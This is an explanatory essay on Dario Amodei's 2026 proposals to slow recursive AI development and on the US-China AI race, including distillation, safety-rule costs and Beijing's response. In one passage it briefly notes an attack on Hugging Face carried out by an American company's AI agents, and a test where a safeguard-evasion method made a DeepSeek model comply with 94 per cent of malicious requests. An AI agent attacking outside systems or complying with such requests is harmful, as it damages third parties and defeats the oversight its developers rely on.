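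In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Two or three waits of 60 to 90 days would use up an American lead of several months if Chinese companies kept going at full speed and learned nothing from American models.

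Chinese companies probably learn from American models, which weakens Amodei's rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. Anthropic's account of distillation supports this. A lab that stays close by copying slows down when the model it copies stops improving, and if it catches up, it must do the next piece of research itself with far fewer chips. A month of American delay would then shorten the lead by less than a month, so "limited by the lead" is stricter than necessary.

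Ordinary safety rules would shorten the lead much less than waiting would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would cut a compute advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Under the eight-month rule, that is a loss of about a week.

Parekh reports that in September Amodei considered slowing down by capping the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but by November he preferred to block models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. The cap would have made American companies give up some of the advantage that export controls protect.

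The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate but agrees with the November essay on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the essay's position as that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. The November rule on remote access had already met one of his September requests.

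Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei answers the point about control in his September essay, where he wants the time because control is uncertain. On military domination he offers one example, AI-driven drones, which depend heavily on the manufacturing strength that Bauschard says he neglects.

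Amodei also wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Shultz objects that he gave no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies had just had serious incidents of their own. Anthropic had offered some evidence in May. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and in a US government test that used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse by people, so they are little evidence of which country's labs are better at keeping control of their own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents.

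### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The US government had turned down most of Amodei's requests on chips.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed three researchers, and People's Daily republished their comments. One of them, Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei believes China would bargain more readily from behind, and if he is right, his plan is consistent. But the plan fails if export controls convince Beijing that any agreement is meant to keep China behind. This concern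 is similar to Ding's warning that the controls damage cooperation on safety.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, said that when people believe AI will decide national security, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. When it announced its own speed limit at the end of November, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh. The rise suggests that the promise of caution did not frighten investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

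The United States and China have still cooperated on AI to some extent. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Chip controls were in force when the two governments agreed to the hotline, though Washington had not yet restricted remote access to chips.
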